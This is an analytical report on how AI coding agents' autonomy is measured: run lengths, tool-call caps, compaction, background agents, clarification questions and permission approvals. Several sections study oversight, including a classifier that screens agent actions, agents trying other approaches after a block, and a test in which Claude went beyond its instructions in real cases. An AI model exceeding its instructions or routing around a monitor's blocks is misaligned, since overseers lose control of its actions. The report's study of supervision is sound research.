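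As Latent Space points out, METR's estimate uses a 50 per cent success rate, while Anthropic's figure is the 99.9th percentile of turn length. Anthropic's figure includes long turns whether or not they succeeded. METR's tasks involve no human interaction and have no real-world consequences, whereas someone using Claude at work may reasonably refuse to delegate a five-hour task that has an even chance of failing.

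Anthropic explains most of these differences and says in a footnote to its study that it does not "attempt to reason across these metrics". But in the main text it uses the comparison to support the claim that there is a deployment overhang. The overhang may exist, but the gap between five hours and 42 minutes is not evidence for it.

Baumann and colleagues also make this comparison, describing their 55-minute tail as well below the 12-hour tasks that METR estimates Claude Code can do half the time. Jellyfish Research uses METR's trend to predict that agents will be able to run for up to four hours on a single task by the end of 2026. But the trend measures how long tasks take humans, so predicting running time from it also requires an estimate of how fast agents work. Opus 4.5 had already passed four hours when measured by human task length.

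In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true value could be considerably higher. The estimate doesn't mean that the model ran for 16 hours.

### How much work people request from Codex

METR measures what models can do on chosen tasks, while OpenAI has tried to estimate how long the tasks people actually give to Codex would take an experienced person without AI. Johnston and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-5 mini, make this estimate for each request from a 0.1 per cent random sample of individual accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data.

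| Users who made at least one request of this size | December 2025 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 30 minutes | – | 80.6% |
| Over one hour | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| Over eight hours | 2.1% | 25.6% |

These are shares of users, not requests. A person who asked for one eight-hour job and a hundred quick fixes during the month would count towards the quarter of users in the bottom row. The shares can also rise just because people use Codex more often and have more chances to make a large request.

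A simple model for testing that explanation assumes that all users are alike and that each request has the same chance of being large. In this model, the number of requests per user would have to rise about 2.8-fold to take the one-hour share from 35.4 to 70.2 per cent, and that increase would take the eight-hour share from 2.1 to only about 6 per cent. The eight-hour share actually rose to 25.6 per cent, which suggests that people were also making larger requests. Real users differ widely, and a change in who uses Codex could produce some of the same pattern, but heavier use alone explains the rise poorly.

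The estimates measure how much human work a request would take, whether or not Codex completes it. If someone asks Codex to build a complete accounting system and it stops after five minutes with a broken prototype, the request can still count as more than eight hours of human work. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes the one-hour requests as estimated to "save" that much human work, but Johnston and colleagues didn't measure savings. To estimate them, they would also need to know whether Codex succeeded and how long the user spent checking and correcting its work.

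GPT-5 mini was instructed to count only hands-on work and ignore waiting, approvals and builds. That suits a measure of task size, because a slow test server doesn't make a task larger. But it means the estimate can't be compared directly with wall-clock duration. In turn B, a human programmer would also have had to wait for the tests, but those 38 minutes would not count towards the human estimate.

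Johnston and colleagues checked the model's time estimates on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers, and were generally longer than those times. This is reasonable evidence that the estimates can distinguish simple problems from complicated ones, but much weaker evidence that they can distinguish a six-hour request from a nine-hour one, especially when the work involves a large existing program.

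METR checked its transcript-reading method on tasks closer to ordinary agent work. Four staff members estimated how long a human would need for the work in 26 of their own transcripts, and another estimated eight from the finished changes and task descriptions. These estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the model's on a logarithmic scale. METR also told the model to count the time needed to reach a design, but not the time needed to write the long documents that agents often produce. Otherwise, an agent could appear to do more human work just by writing more.

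OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) calls the Codex thresholds "directional rather than exact". The Next Web, a technology news site, points out that every statistic in the study comes from OpenAI, which has a financial incentive to promote Codex. Two of the study's academic authors worked on it as paid OpenAI contractors. An independent check would be particularly useful for the eight-hour figure, because the Codeforces comparison provides little evidence about tasks of that length.

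Johnston and colleagues also found that the first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to be for work that would take a person over an hour. People tend to start with the largest piece of work and follow it with narrower refinements. The average request size over all turns can therefore fall when people add more small corrections, even if their opening requests are getting larger.

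## How software limits and background operation set the length of a run

The harness may stop an agent before it finishes a task, so a run can be short even when the user makes a large request and trusts the agent completely. Agent developers limit how many tool calls an agent can make, how long it can work, how much it can spend and how much text it can read. They have changed many of these limits since 2024, and each change can alter run lengths even if the models and users stay the same.

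### Caps on tool calls

Cursor has changed its cap on tool calls several times. In December 2024, its agent stopped by default after 10 calls (*Default stop the agent after 10 tool calls*, 2024). In another forum thread, *Get rid of agent limit*, a user quotes the notice, in which Cursor called the agent experimental and invited people to write in if they wanted a higher limit. By January 2025 the cap was 25. One user in that thread kept telling the agent never to stop at the limit, but this didn't work because the harness enforced the cap.

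Cursor later raised the cap to 200 for customers on its new Pro pricing but kept it at 25 for team plans and older Pro subscriptions, according to a reply on the company's behalf in *Increase the 25 tool calls limit*. Under the old billing rules, set out in Cursor's *Tools*, a user who reached the cap could press "Continue" and use another request to get more calls. Under the new pricing, extra calls used up more of the customer's monthly allowance anyway, so Cursor had less reason to interrupt. Because of this billing difference, two customers running the same model on the same task could have had caps of 25 and 200. According to its current documentation, Cursor sets no limit on tool calls during a task.

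Turn B in the example session needed 24 calls. Under a cap of 10, it would split into three runs of 10, 10 and 4 calls, and the user would have to continue it twice. Under a cap of 25, it would be a single run. Raising the cap therefore increases the longest series from 10 calls to 24 and, if each "Continue" counts as an intervention, cuts interventions in the session from four to two. Anthropic used longer series and fewer human messages as part of its evidence that its staff were delegating more, but in this example the higher cap alone produces both changes.

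Even the count of interventions depends on the software version. According to a reply in *How to Continue When 25 Tool Call Limit is Reached*, users of older versions of Cursor typed "continue" at the limit, while newer versions added an option to resume. An analyst who counts typed messages might miss interventions made with the resume option.

The effect on published statistics can be large. Suppose the number of calls a task needs is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10, and users always continue after a stop. The table counts each continuation as a new run.

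| Cap | Median calls per run | Mean | 99.9th percentile | Runs that end at the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 7 | 6.3 | 10 | 37% |
| 25 | 7 | 9.2 | 25 | 8% |
| 200 | 7 | 10 | 69 | Almost none |
| None | 7 | 10 | 69 | None |

With a cap of 10, a chart of run lengths would have a spike at 10 and nothing beyond it. As the cap rises, the spike shrinks and a long tail appears. The 99.9th percentile grows almost sevenfold while the median stays at 7, even though users are asking for the same work.

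Anthropic found a similar pattern of flat medians and longer tails in Claude Code, but a higher cap on calls probably wasn't the cause. According to Anthropic's *CLI reference*, the option to limit rounds of tool use applies only to non-interactive runs and is off by default. Unless this option worked differently in late 2025, interactive users had no such cap that Anthropic could have raised.

Raising a cap is partly a decision to give agents more autonomy, as someone who holds the delegation view could argue. Cursor may have been more willing to let its agent continue once it stopped regarding the feature as experimental, and users in the forum defended some limit as protection against endless loops. But the jump in run length would occur on the day the company changed the setting, and its size would depend on how restrictive the old cap had been. It would not show when the model became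 reliable enough to continue, or whether users had changed what they delegated.

Smaller companies have made similar changes. TeamDay's *Smarter Agents, Better Navigation* (2026) announced in April that the company's agents would no longer stop after a fixed number of steps but run for as long as a task required. This change alone probably made TeamDay's longest runs longer that month.

Some harnesses make it hard to tell when a limit has cut a run short. Cognipeer's *Limits and Token Management* describes a harness that skips any tool calls beyond the limit and adds a message that makes the agent wrap up. The log can then end with an ordinary final answer, as if the agent had finished. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, instead records a separate stop reason when a run uses up its budget. An analyst could use this record to remove those runs or report them separately.

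### Limits on time and spending

Other limits restrict time or spending. The values below come from Anthropic's *Tools reference*, GitHub's troubleshooting guide, GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026) and Docker's *Budget*.

| Product | Limit | At the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, single command | 2 minutes by default, up to 10 if Claude requests it | Most commands continue in the background |
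| Copilot cloud agent on GitHub Actions | 1 hour for a stuck session | The session ends |
| Copilot command-line agent | Optional spending limit | Attended runs pause; unattended runs end |
| Docker's agents | Optional limits on money, tokens or working time | The run stops and a message names the limit |

The Claude Code limit affects how much waiting time is included in a turn. Suppose a test command takes 38 minutes. After ten minutes at most, Claude Code moves the command to the background, and Claude can do other work. If Claude has nothing else to do, it may report that the tests are still running and end its turn. A harness that made Claude wait for the result would record a much longer turn for the same tests.

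The exceptions are commands that begin with "sleep", which tells the computer to wait, commands that use the version-control program git, and some complicated commands that Claude Code can't fully interpret. Claude Code stops these at their timeout. The user can change both time limits, so two people may get different turn durations from the same model running the same tests.

GitHub's one-hour timeout could have the opposite effect by adding long runs in which the agent accomplishes little. GitHub's earlier guidance applied the timeout to any stuck session, but in the current version GitHub mentions only sessions on GitHub Actions, its service for running automated jobs. Copilot can now also work in a separate cloud sandbox. An analyst comparing session lengths before and after that change would need to know where each session ran.

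A spending limit also limits run length, and the number of calls it allows depends on the model's price. If each tool call costs 10 cents, a $5 budget allows 50 calls. If the price halves, the agent can make 100 calls even though its owner has authorised no more spending.

GitHub's limit is a soft cap. Copilot lets a response in progress finish because the cost is known only after the response arrives. Spending by subagents and on compaction also counts towards the limit. In an attended session, reaching the limit adds a human intervention, because Copilot prompts the user to raise it before continuing the task. In an unattended session, reaching the limit ends the run.

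Usage quotas apply across many runs and can interrupt any of them. In the forum thread *There's no longer an unlimited agent‑request "Pro Mode"*, a Cursor customer complains of being forced, in the middle of a task, to pay more, switch models or wait until the next billing cycle. Waiting may stretch the session to weeks of calendar time, and paying adds a human intervention, but neither effect has much to do with how independently the agent was working.

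Prices can also encourage people to put more work into one run. Under the pricing that GitHub (2025) introduced in July, a session with Copilot's coding agent used one premium request from the customer's allowance, however long it took. By September, a comment asking for changes to Copilot's work started a new session, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent remembers context within the same pull request* (2025). A customer who sent five small tasks in one session would therefore use one premium request instead of five. Run length could rise just because customers were trying to save requests.

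### How compaction extends a run

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Since the harness sends the whole history back to the model on every pass of the loop, a long run eventually fills the window. In January 2025, a Cursor user complained in *Agent default stop (25 tool calls) immediately followed by "Conversation too long..."* about hitting the tool-call limit and then the conversation-length limit. The user suggested a button to start a new conversation and carry over the "essence" of the old one.

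Compaction does much the same thing without requiring a new conversation. The details vary between harnesses, but a typical version works like this:

1. Before calling the model, the harness estimates how many tokens the next prompt will contain.
2. If the prompt is over a threshold, the harness has a model summarise the older part of the history.
3. The harness replaces that part with the summary. It usually keeps the standing instructions and the most recent messages in full.
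4. The agent continues from the shorter history until it reaches the threshold again.

Cognipeer gives developers separate settings for the threshold, the target size of the history after summarising and the length of each summary. The target size determines how much room the agent gets back.

Suppose a model has a context window of 200,000 tokens, the first prompt takes up 20,000, and each tool call adds 3,000. Without compaction, the window is full after 60 calls. If the harness instead compacts the history to 50,000 tokens whenever it reaches 170,000, the first compaction comes after 50 calls and each later one after another 40. A run of 500 calls is then possible with 12 compactions, although the model can never read more than 200,000 tokens at a time. A company that adds compaction to its harness could therefore make its longest runs several times longer without changing the model.

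Summarizing loses detail. A summary may record that a test failed but leave out the exact error message, or mention an edit but not why the agent rejected a simpler one. The agent can often recover facts about the code by reopening the files, but these extra calls make the run longer without advancing the work. An instruction that the user gave once in conversation is harder to recover. If the user wrote "don't change the billing code" and a summary omits it, the agent may later change that code.

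Repeated summaries make this worse. If a detail has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each summary, it has only about a 54 per cent chance of surviving 12. Real summaries won't lose details at random, since a model tends to keep the important ones, but small losses can still add up over a long run.

People can reduce the problem by keeping important information outside the conversation. In OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, an employee describes saving the specification, plan, constraints and current status in files that Codex could reread. In September 2025, GitHub's Copilot agent began retaining context between sessions on the same pull request. Before that, it explored the project and reread the same files in each session. Better memory can therefore reduce the number of tool calls for the same follow-up work, so a shorter run may reflect a better harness.

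### Why many deployed agents stop within ten steps

Most of the evidence so far comes from coding products. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied agents in 26 fields, including finance and healthcare. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, then focused on 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use.

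Sixty of those respondents answered the question about how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. About 68 per cent chose roughly 10 steps or fewer, and 47 per cent chose fewer than 5. The margin of error on the first figure would be about 12 percentage points either way for a random sample, but Pan and colleagues recruited people at AI events and through professional networks. They advise against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

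In the interviews, teams said they limited steps mainly because their problems were complex, the agent might plan the same task differently each time, and users couldn't always wait for a long run. But two-thirds of the survey respondents who answered a question about delay could accept a response time of minutes or more. If a step takes ten seconds, an agent can complete ten steps in under two minutes, so many of these systems could run longer if delay were the only concern. Reliability seems to be the more important reason, and it was also the respondents' top development challenge.

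Often the limit is built into the workflow, so a developer can't lift it by raising a single number. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the team had defined the order of the work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The agent does each part by itself, but it can't decide to add a fourth. A better model might do all three parts more accurately without taking more steps. Only one team allowed unconstrained exploration, in a sandbox with strict automated checks.

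These results are hard to compare with Claude Code's average of ten actions per prompt because Pan and colleagues asked developers to describe their systems, while Anthropic counted actions in usage records. An average of ten can also include runs of over 100 actions, which a fixed ten-step workflow would never produce. Still, the survey is useful evidence against assuming that agents in other fields work like coding agents. Research prototypes in the survey also had higher step counts, so a company may well shorten an agent's runs before releasing it to customers.

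### Background agents and the time until someone returns

The user of an interactive agent is often waiting for the result and may reply soon after it arrives. A background agent may finish hours before anyone looks at the result, like the invoice agent that made its payment on a Friday evening. GitHub's Copilot coding agent also runs this way. It opens a draft pull request, works in the background and then requests a review.

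When an agent runs in the background, the time between human messages depends on when a developer returns. If the developer assigns a task at 5 p.m. and comments on the result at 9 the next morning, that time is 16 hours, whether the agent finished at 5.20 p.m. or at 2 a.m.

Some background work has no natural end. Cursor lets users give an agent a long-lived objective to work towards until it is met. Users can also give it a prompt to repeat at intervals until they stop it. If no one sets an interval, the agent chooses when to wake up. If an agent checks a website for two minutes every hour for 30 days, an analyst could describe this as 720 two-minute runs, 24 hours of work or one month-long run.

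Osmani's *Long-running Agents* distinguishes long-horizon reasoning from long-running execution. Long-horizon reasoning means planning and carrying out many steps that depend on each other. Long-running execution means only that the agent's process stays active for hours or days, as a monitoring service might. The website checker runs for a long time but may never need to plan more than one check.

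Anthropic's series of turn durations covers only interactive sessions, so its best-known chart leaves out background agents. This omission can make an increase in delegation look like a decrease. Suppose 1,000 out of a million interactive turns last more than 45 minutes, and users then move half of those long jobs to background agents. Under the earlier assumption about how quickly long turns become rarer, the interactive 99.9th percentile would fall from 45 minutes to about 31, even though users would be giving agents the same jobs and supervising them less.

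The shift to background work could be substantial outside coding too. Fifteen of the 20 systems Pan and colleagues examined in interviews could work without an immediate response, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. For these systems, the agent's start and stop times would be much more informative than the times of human messages.

### Record runs

The longest runs that companies publicise last far longer than any in the usual statistics on usage. The table includes two runs that customers or employees described and several that Cursor chose as examples.

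| Task | Running time | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A design tool built from an empty project, OpenAI | About 25 hours | 30,000 lines of code; testable but not ready for production |
| A rebuilt login and permissions system, Cursor | 25 hours | Completed |
| A mobile app based on a web app, Cursor | 30 hours | Completed |
| A chat platform connected to an existing tool, Cursor | 36 hours | Completed |
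| A large software project, Cursor customer | 52 hours | A pull request with 151,000 lines |
| A web browser built by many agents, Cursor | One week | Something that "kind of works" |

The OpenAI run was a deliberate stress test, which OpenAI calls "an experiment, not a production rollout". The employee gave Codex full access to an empty project, set the model to its highest reasoning level and wrote a detailed specification with rules for deciding when each part was done. Codex divided the work into milestones, ran checks after each one and fixed any failures before moving on. It used about 13 million tokens. No one had to intervene for 25 hours, but the employee had settled many questions before the run began.

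Cursor also moved some human involvement to the beginning of a run. *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (Cursor, 2026) explains that the company's long-running agents propose a plan and wait for approval before they start. Several agents then check each other's work. The browser was a separate experiment by a swarm of agents, which Goldman (2026) reports ran for a week without human intervention, so it would be misleading to call it a week-long run by one agent.

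These examples show that such runs are possible, but not how often they happen or succeed, because nobody has published the number of attempts. If a long run had only a 5 per cent chance of working, a company that tried 20 times would have about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success to write about. One 52-hour run among a million short ones would have no visible effect on the 99.9th percentile.

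Cursor goes beyond single examples and states that agents in its preview "commonly ran for more than a day", but it doesn't give the share that did. Its forum post about the same preview, *Share your experience with Long-running Agents*, uses the phrase "hours or even days", which could be true even if most runs lasted three hours. The participants were also trying out a product designed for long tasks. Cursor does report that long-running agents produced much larger pull requests than other agents and that people accepted them at a similar rate. This is better evidence of the runs' usefulness than their length, though the company gives no figures in the text.

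A comparison by Tejas Haveri, a Cursor customer, bears more directly on the harness. He gave the same bug-fixing prompt to a local agent and a long-running one, both using the same model. The local agent fixed the bug fairly quickly. The long-running agent went on to look for unusual cases, fix similar bugs elsewhere and write more tests. Cursor published this as a testimonial, and it covers only one task, but the long-running agent's extra work can't have come from a difference in the model or the prompt.

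## What pauses, questions and permission requests say about autonomy

A cap on tool calls stops an agent after a fixed number of calls, whatever it is doing. Other stops depend on the situation and involve a person. In a permission request, the harness pauses the agent until someone decides whether to allow a particular action. In a clarification question, the model itself pauses the run to get an answer from the user. In an interruption, the user halts the agent while it is still working.

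Suppose that in turn B of the example session, which has 24 tool calls, the agent asked for permission after calls 8 and 16 and the user approved both requests.

| Counting rule | Tool calls in each run | Longest run | Mean | Human interventions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An approval doesn't end a run | 3, 24, 6 | 24 | 11 | 2 |
| An approval ends a run | 3, 8, 8, 8, 6 | 8 | 6.6 | 4 |

The agent does the same work whether or not approvals are counted as human input. If the user repeats the session with auto-approve on, an analyst who counts approvals will see the longest run triple, while one who ignores them will see no change.

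### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's February 2026 study found that experienced Claude Code users run full auto-approve in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with 20 per cent for new users. They also interrupt more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with about 10 sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that users move from approving actions to monitoring them as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, long runs don't mean that people have stopped supervising. Requiring human approval for every action would then add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

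The switch to auto-approve probably can't explain the whole rise in interruptions, from 5 per cent of new users' turns to 9 per cent of experienced users' turns. Suppose that new users run 20 per cent of their turns on auto-approve, experienced users run 40 per cent, and experience makes no other difference. Both groups would then have to interrupt 21 per cent of turns with auto-approve and only 1 per cent without it. That 21-fold difference seems too large.

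Longer turns may partly explain why experienced users interrupt more often. If every tool call has the same small chance of prompting an interruption, users who interrupt 5 per cent of their turns would interrupt 9 per cent once those turns contained 1.84 times as many calls, even if they watched no more closely. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. As with auto-approve, the people who reach hundreds of sessions may also have behaved differently from the start.

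Anthropic found less human involvement in complex work on its API too. Claude identified some human involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. That is a good reason to approve fewer steps, but it doesn't show that customers monitor these agents instead.

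### Why Claude stops to ask

In a sample of 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Interruptions also rose with complexity, but more slowly. Anthropic then had Claude examine 500,000 completed turns and group the reasons it had stopped.

| Claude's reason for stopping | Share |
| --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
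| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get confirmation before acting | 11% |

Unclear requests and choices between approaches make up 48 per cent of these stops, and often only the user can settle them. Another 33 per cent concern information or access that Claude presumably couldn't get by itself. A user could prevent some of these by supplying the right password in advance. Runs would then get longer because Claude had broader permissions, even though its judgment about when to ask hadn't improved.

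Anthropic takes the doubling of questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Complex tasks also involve more decisions, so even a model that stopped to ask at random points would ask more often on them. The doubling alone can't rule this out.

Training also affects how often a model asks questions. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so a new model could ask more or less often than the last one, which would change run lengths even if users stayed the same. The model itself judges which decisions the user should make. If it guesses instead of asking, the run is longer and the log contains no stop.

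Users' reasons for interrupting are also mixed. Most often, in 32 per cent of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude. In another 14 per cent, they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. These interruptions shorten a run but aren't evidence that anything went wrong.

### Fewer questions in SWE-chat

In the open SWE-chat collection, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns, depending on how much of the saved code the agent had written. Users therefore stopped Claude more often than it stopped to ask them something, the opposite of what Anthropic found for the same product. Baumann and colleagues were surprised by how few questions there were, and suggest that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they are learning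 when to seek guidance.

Part of the gap probably comes from what each study counts as a question. Claude Code has a tool for offering the user a set of options, and Baumann and colleagues illustrate clarification with a call to this tool. The collection contains 8,601 such calls, or just under four per 100 prompts, which is about what one would expect if they counted only questions asked through the tool. A count of tool calls would miss questions that Claude asks in an ordinary message, such as "Should I update the tests as well?" Anthropic had Claude read each pause in context, so its method could pick up these questions.

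The different rules for ending a turn can't explain the gap, because Anthropic's rule lowers its rate relative to SWE-chat's. Suppose Claude asks one question in each of 10 turns out of 100. In SWE-chat a question doesn't end a turn, so the rate is 10 per cent. Under Anthropic's rule each question splits a turn in two, which gives 10 questions in 110 turns, or 9.1 per cent.

Plans are harder to classify because logs can record an interruption when Claude has already paused for approval. In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude writes a plan and waits for the user to accept it before changing any code. The call that presents the plan makes up only 0.1 per cent of tool calls in SWE-chat, but it was the last call in 14.7 per cent of interrupted turns. Baumann and colleagues infer that users often interrupt at this point to redirect the agent.

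If every plan counted as a stop by Claude, and rejected plans no longer counted as interruptions, Claude would stop itself more often than users interrupted it, as in Anthropic's study. This estimate assumes that Claude Code, which supplied about 69 per cent of SWE-chat's sessions, also supplied 69 per cent of the prompts. Claude would then have presented a plan in roughly 1.9 per cent of its turns. Counting those plans would raise Claude's stops from about 3 to 5 per cent of turns, and removing the rejected ones from the interruptions would lower those from 4.5 to 3.8 per cent.

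Differences in the work may also matter. About 13 per cent of SWE-chat prompts ask for routine version-control operations, such as saving or merging changes, which seldom require the agent to ask a question. Because the transcripts are public, another team could settle much of this by having a model label every question, including those in ordinary text.

### Supervision before and after a run

Users in SWE-chat mostly correct the agent after it has finished. After about 46 per cent of prompts, the user's next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. That is about ten times the rate of interruptions. These messages don't shorten the run that came before them, so an agent can have long runs and still need correcting almost half the time.

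The 46 per cent is approximate. A small language model sorted the messages, and it agreed with human labels on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases. If it mislabels pushback and other messages at the same rate, the true share is about 43 per cent. If its only mistake is labelling other messages as pushback, the true share is about 25 per cent. Under its instructions, a change of mind also counts as a correction, so "on second thought, skip the tests" is labelled pushback even if the agent did what the user first asked.

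Interviews with developers also suggest that people supervise agents mostly before or after a run. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes four kinds of oversight among 17 developers interviewed in July and August 2025. Developers set limits in advance, worked out a plan with the agent, watched it work, or reviewed the result. They talked most about reviewing results and rarely watched in real time. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at it or at the action log usually skimmed.

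This is some evidence against the idea that experienced users replace approvals with active monitoring. But these developers tended to split work into small tasks, which left little to watch, and 12 of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers. The interviews also took place before the months that Anthropic studied. People who later gave agents hour-long tasks may have watched them more closely or left them unattended.

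Review after the run has its own weaknesses. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that unfamiliar code was hard to check, and some relied on passing tests or on the agent's plan instead. Others were very thorough, and one read and approved every line. A developer who reads every line and one who only checks that the tests pass could have identical run lengths and interruption rates.

Interrupting is also less useful than the monitoring argument implies. One developer found that an agent that had gone off course didn't recover when given the right context, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. A log would show this as two shorter runs, although both were attempts at the same task.

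### Why permission requests become rare

A user may receive few permission requests because they have learned to trust the agent, because they clicked "don't ask again" when they got tired of being asked, or because they left a permissive default in place. Their harness may also have another model check the agent's actions, or use a sandbox that makes most requests unnecessary. The run can be equally long in all of these cases.

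Habit probably plays a large part in how users answer permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent. Anthropic argues that a rate this high suggests many people are clicking without reading. However, a user who read every request carefully would also approve 97 per cent of them if 97 per cent were harmless, and Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

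Anthropic contrasts this with plans, of which users reject 39 per cent. SWE-chat supports that figure. If Claude Code supplied 69 per cent of SWE-chat's prompts, users interrupted just after Claude presented about 1,050 of 2,966 plans, or 35 per cent. People clearly read plans, but the contrast doesn't prove that they ignore commands, because a plan is easier to understand than a command and someone may reject a plan just to ask for a small change.

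An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent may also be partly because people who approve everything quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests. Even so, refusals this rare make it hard to treat an approval as proof that someone checked the action.

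Sometimes a permission request doesn't contain enough information for a proper check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. Among 290 incident reports, 80 involved actions that users had set to run automatically and 31 involved uninformative requests. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic actions or uninformative requests lead to harm.

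Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners' decisions about permissions depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running. How closely they checked also varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. The researchers therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Someone who approves ten commands on a deadline may not want the agent to run the same commands without asking the next morning.

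A single change to a permission setting can stop requests for months, so fewer requests over that period don't necessarily mean that the user's trust lasted as long. By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had either bypassed permissions at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Automatic screening adds another complication. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an alternative to manual approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In outline, it works as follows:

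1. The harness allows actions that only read information, and edits to files within the project.
2. A separate Claude model judges most other actions by comparing them with the user's messages and the earlier tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.
3. If the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach.
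4. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness asks a person.

On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had fixed a different setting. Permission requests would have fallen sharply that week even if nobody had come to trust Claude more, so counts from before and after that date are not directly comparable.

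Fewer human approvals don't necessarily mean less control. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic warned that someone who reviews every action carefully might be worse off with auto mode. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approvals don't keep people safe but would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

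Cursor has made a similar change. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a small model, now on by default for new users, that reviews actions the user's allowlist or the sandbox doesn't already cover. The model blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and about 7 per cent of chats are interrupted at least once as a result. Many blocks never reach the user because the agent finds another way to continue. An analyst who counts only human stops would miss these blocks, even though they changed what the agent did.

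### Counting stops on completed tasks

Run length counts an agent's unsupervised work whether or not it finishes the task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures that count stops for human approval only on tasks the agent completes. The measures are for agents that label data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. The harness checks these labels before each tool call and requests approval only if the call would break a security policy. For example, an agent might need approval to make a payment after reading an email from a stranger.

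Let n be the number of tasks and vᵢ the number of calls in task i that need approval. The human-in-the-loop load, or HITL load, adds up the approvals over completed tasks. The task completion rate with at most k interventions, TCR@k, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with no more than k approvals each:

HITL load = sum of vᵢ over completed tasks

TCR@k = (completed tasks with vᵢ ≤ k) / n

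Suppose an agent attempts five tasks.

| Task | Completed? | Approvals needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | 3 |
| 5 | No | 12 |

The human-in-the-loop (HITL) load is 4. The agent completes 40 per cent of the tasks with no approvals (TCR@0), 60 per cent with at most one (TCR@1) and 80 per cent with at most three (TCR@3). Allowing more approvals can't raise the rate, because the agent fails the fifth task anyway.

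Kolluri and colleagues exclude failed tasks from the HITL load because their agents often kept trying forbidden actions without making progress, and a real user would have given up. This means an agent can lower its HITL load by failing. If the agent in the example also failed task 4, its load would drop from 4 to 1, but its TCR@3 would fall from 80 to 60 per cent, so the two measures need to be read together.

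An agent's autonomy can also depend on where it stops to ask for permission. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email containing a to-do list of ten items, each requiring an action that needs approval. The agent can ask ten times, or it can ask the user once to confirm that the email is trustworthy and then do all ten. The second method cuts the number of requests from ten to one, but it gives the agent more authority because the user no longer sees each action before it happens.

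No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would grant it. Neither measure includes clarification questions or interruptions, so they show how much approval a security policy requires rather than how people supervise agents. Applying them to real usage would also require a reliable way to tell whether each task succeeded.

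### Telling useful pauses from needless ones

A pause is useful if it improves what the agent does, or has a reasonable chance of doing so. The rate at which an agent stops doesn't measure this. For example, an agent that asks what colour a button should be but deletes a database without asking has the same question rate as one that picks the colour itself and asks before deleting the database.

A company could have the model privately record its best guess at the user's answer before it asks a clarification question. If the guesses nearly always matched the answers for a certain kind of question, the model could stop asking that kind, at least where the action was easy to undo. If the guesses were often wrong, asking was probably worth the delay. The test would take little extra effort, because users would answer the questions as they do now.

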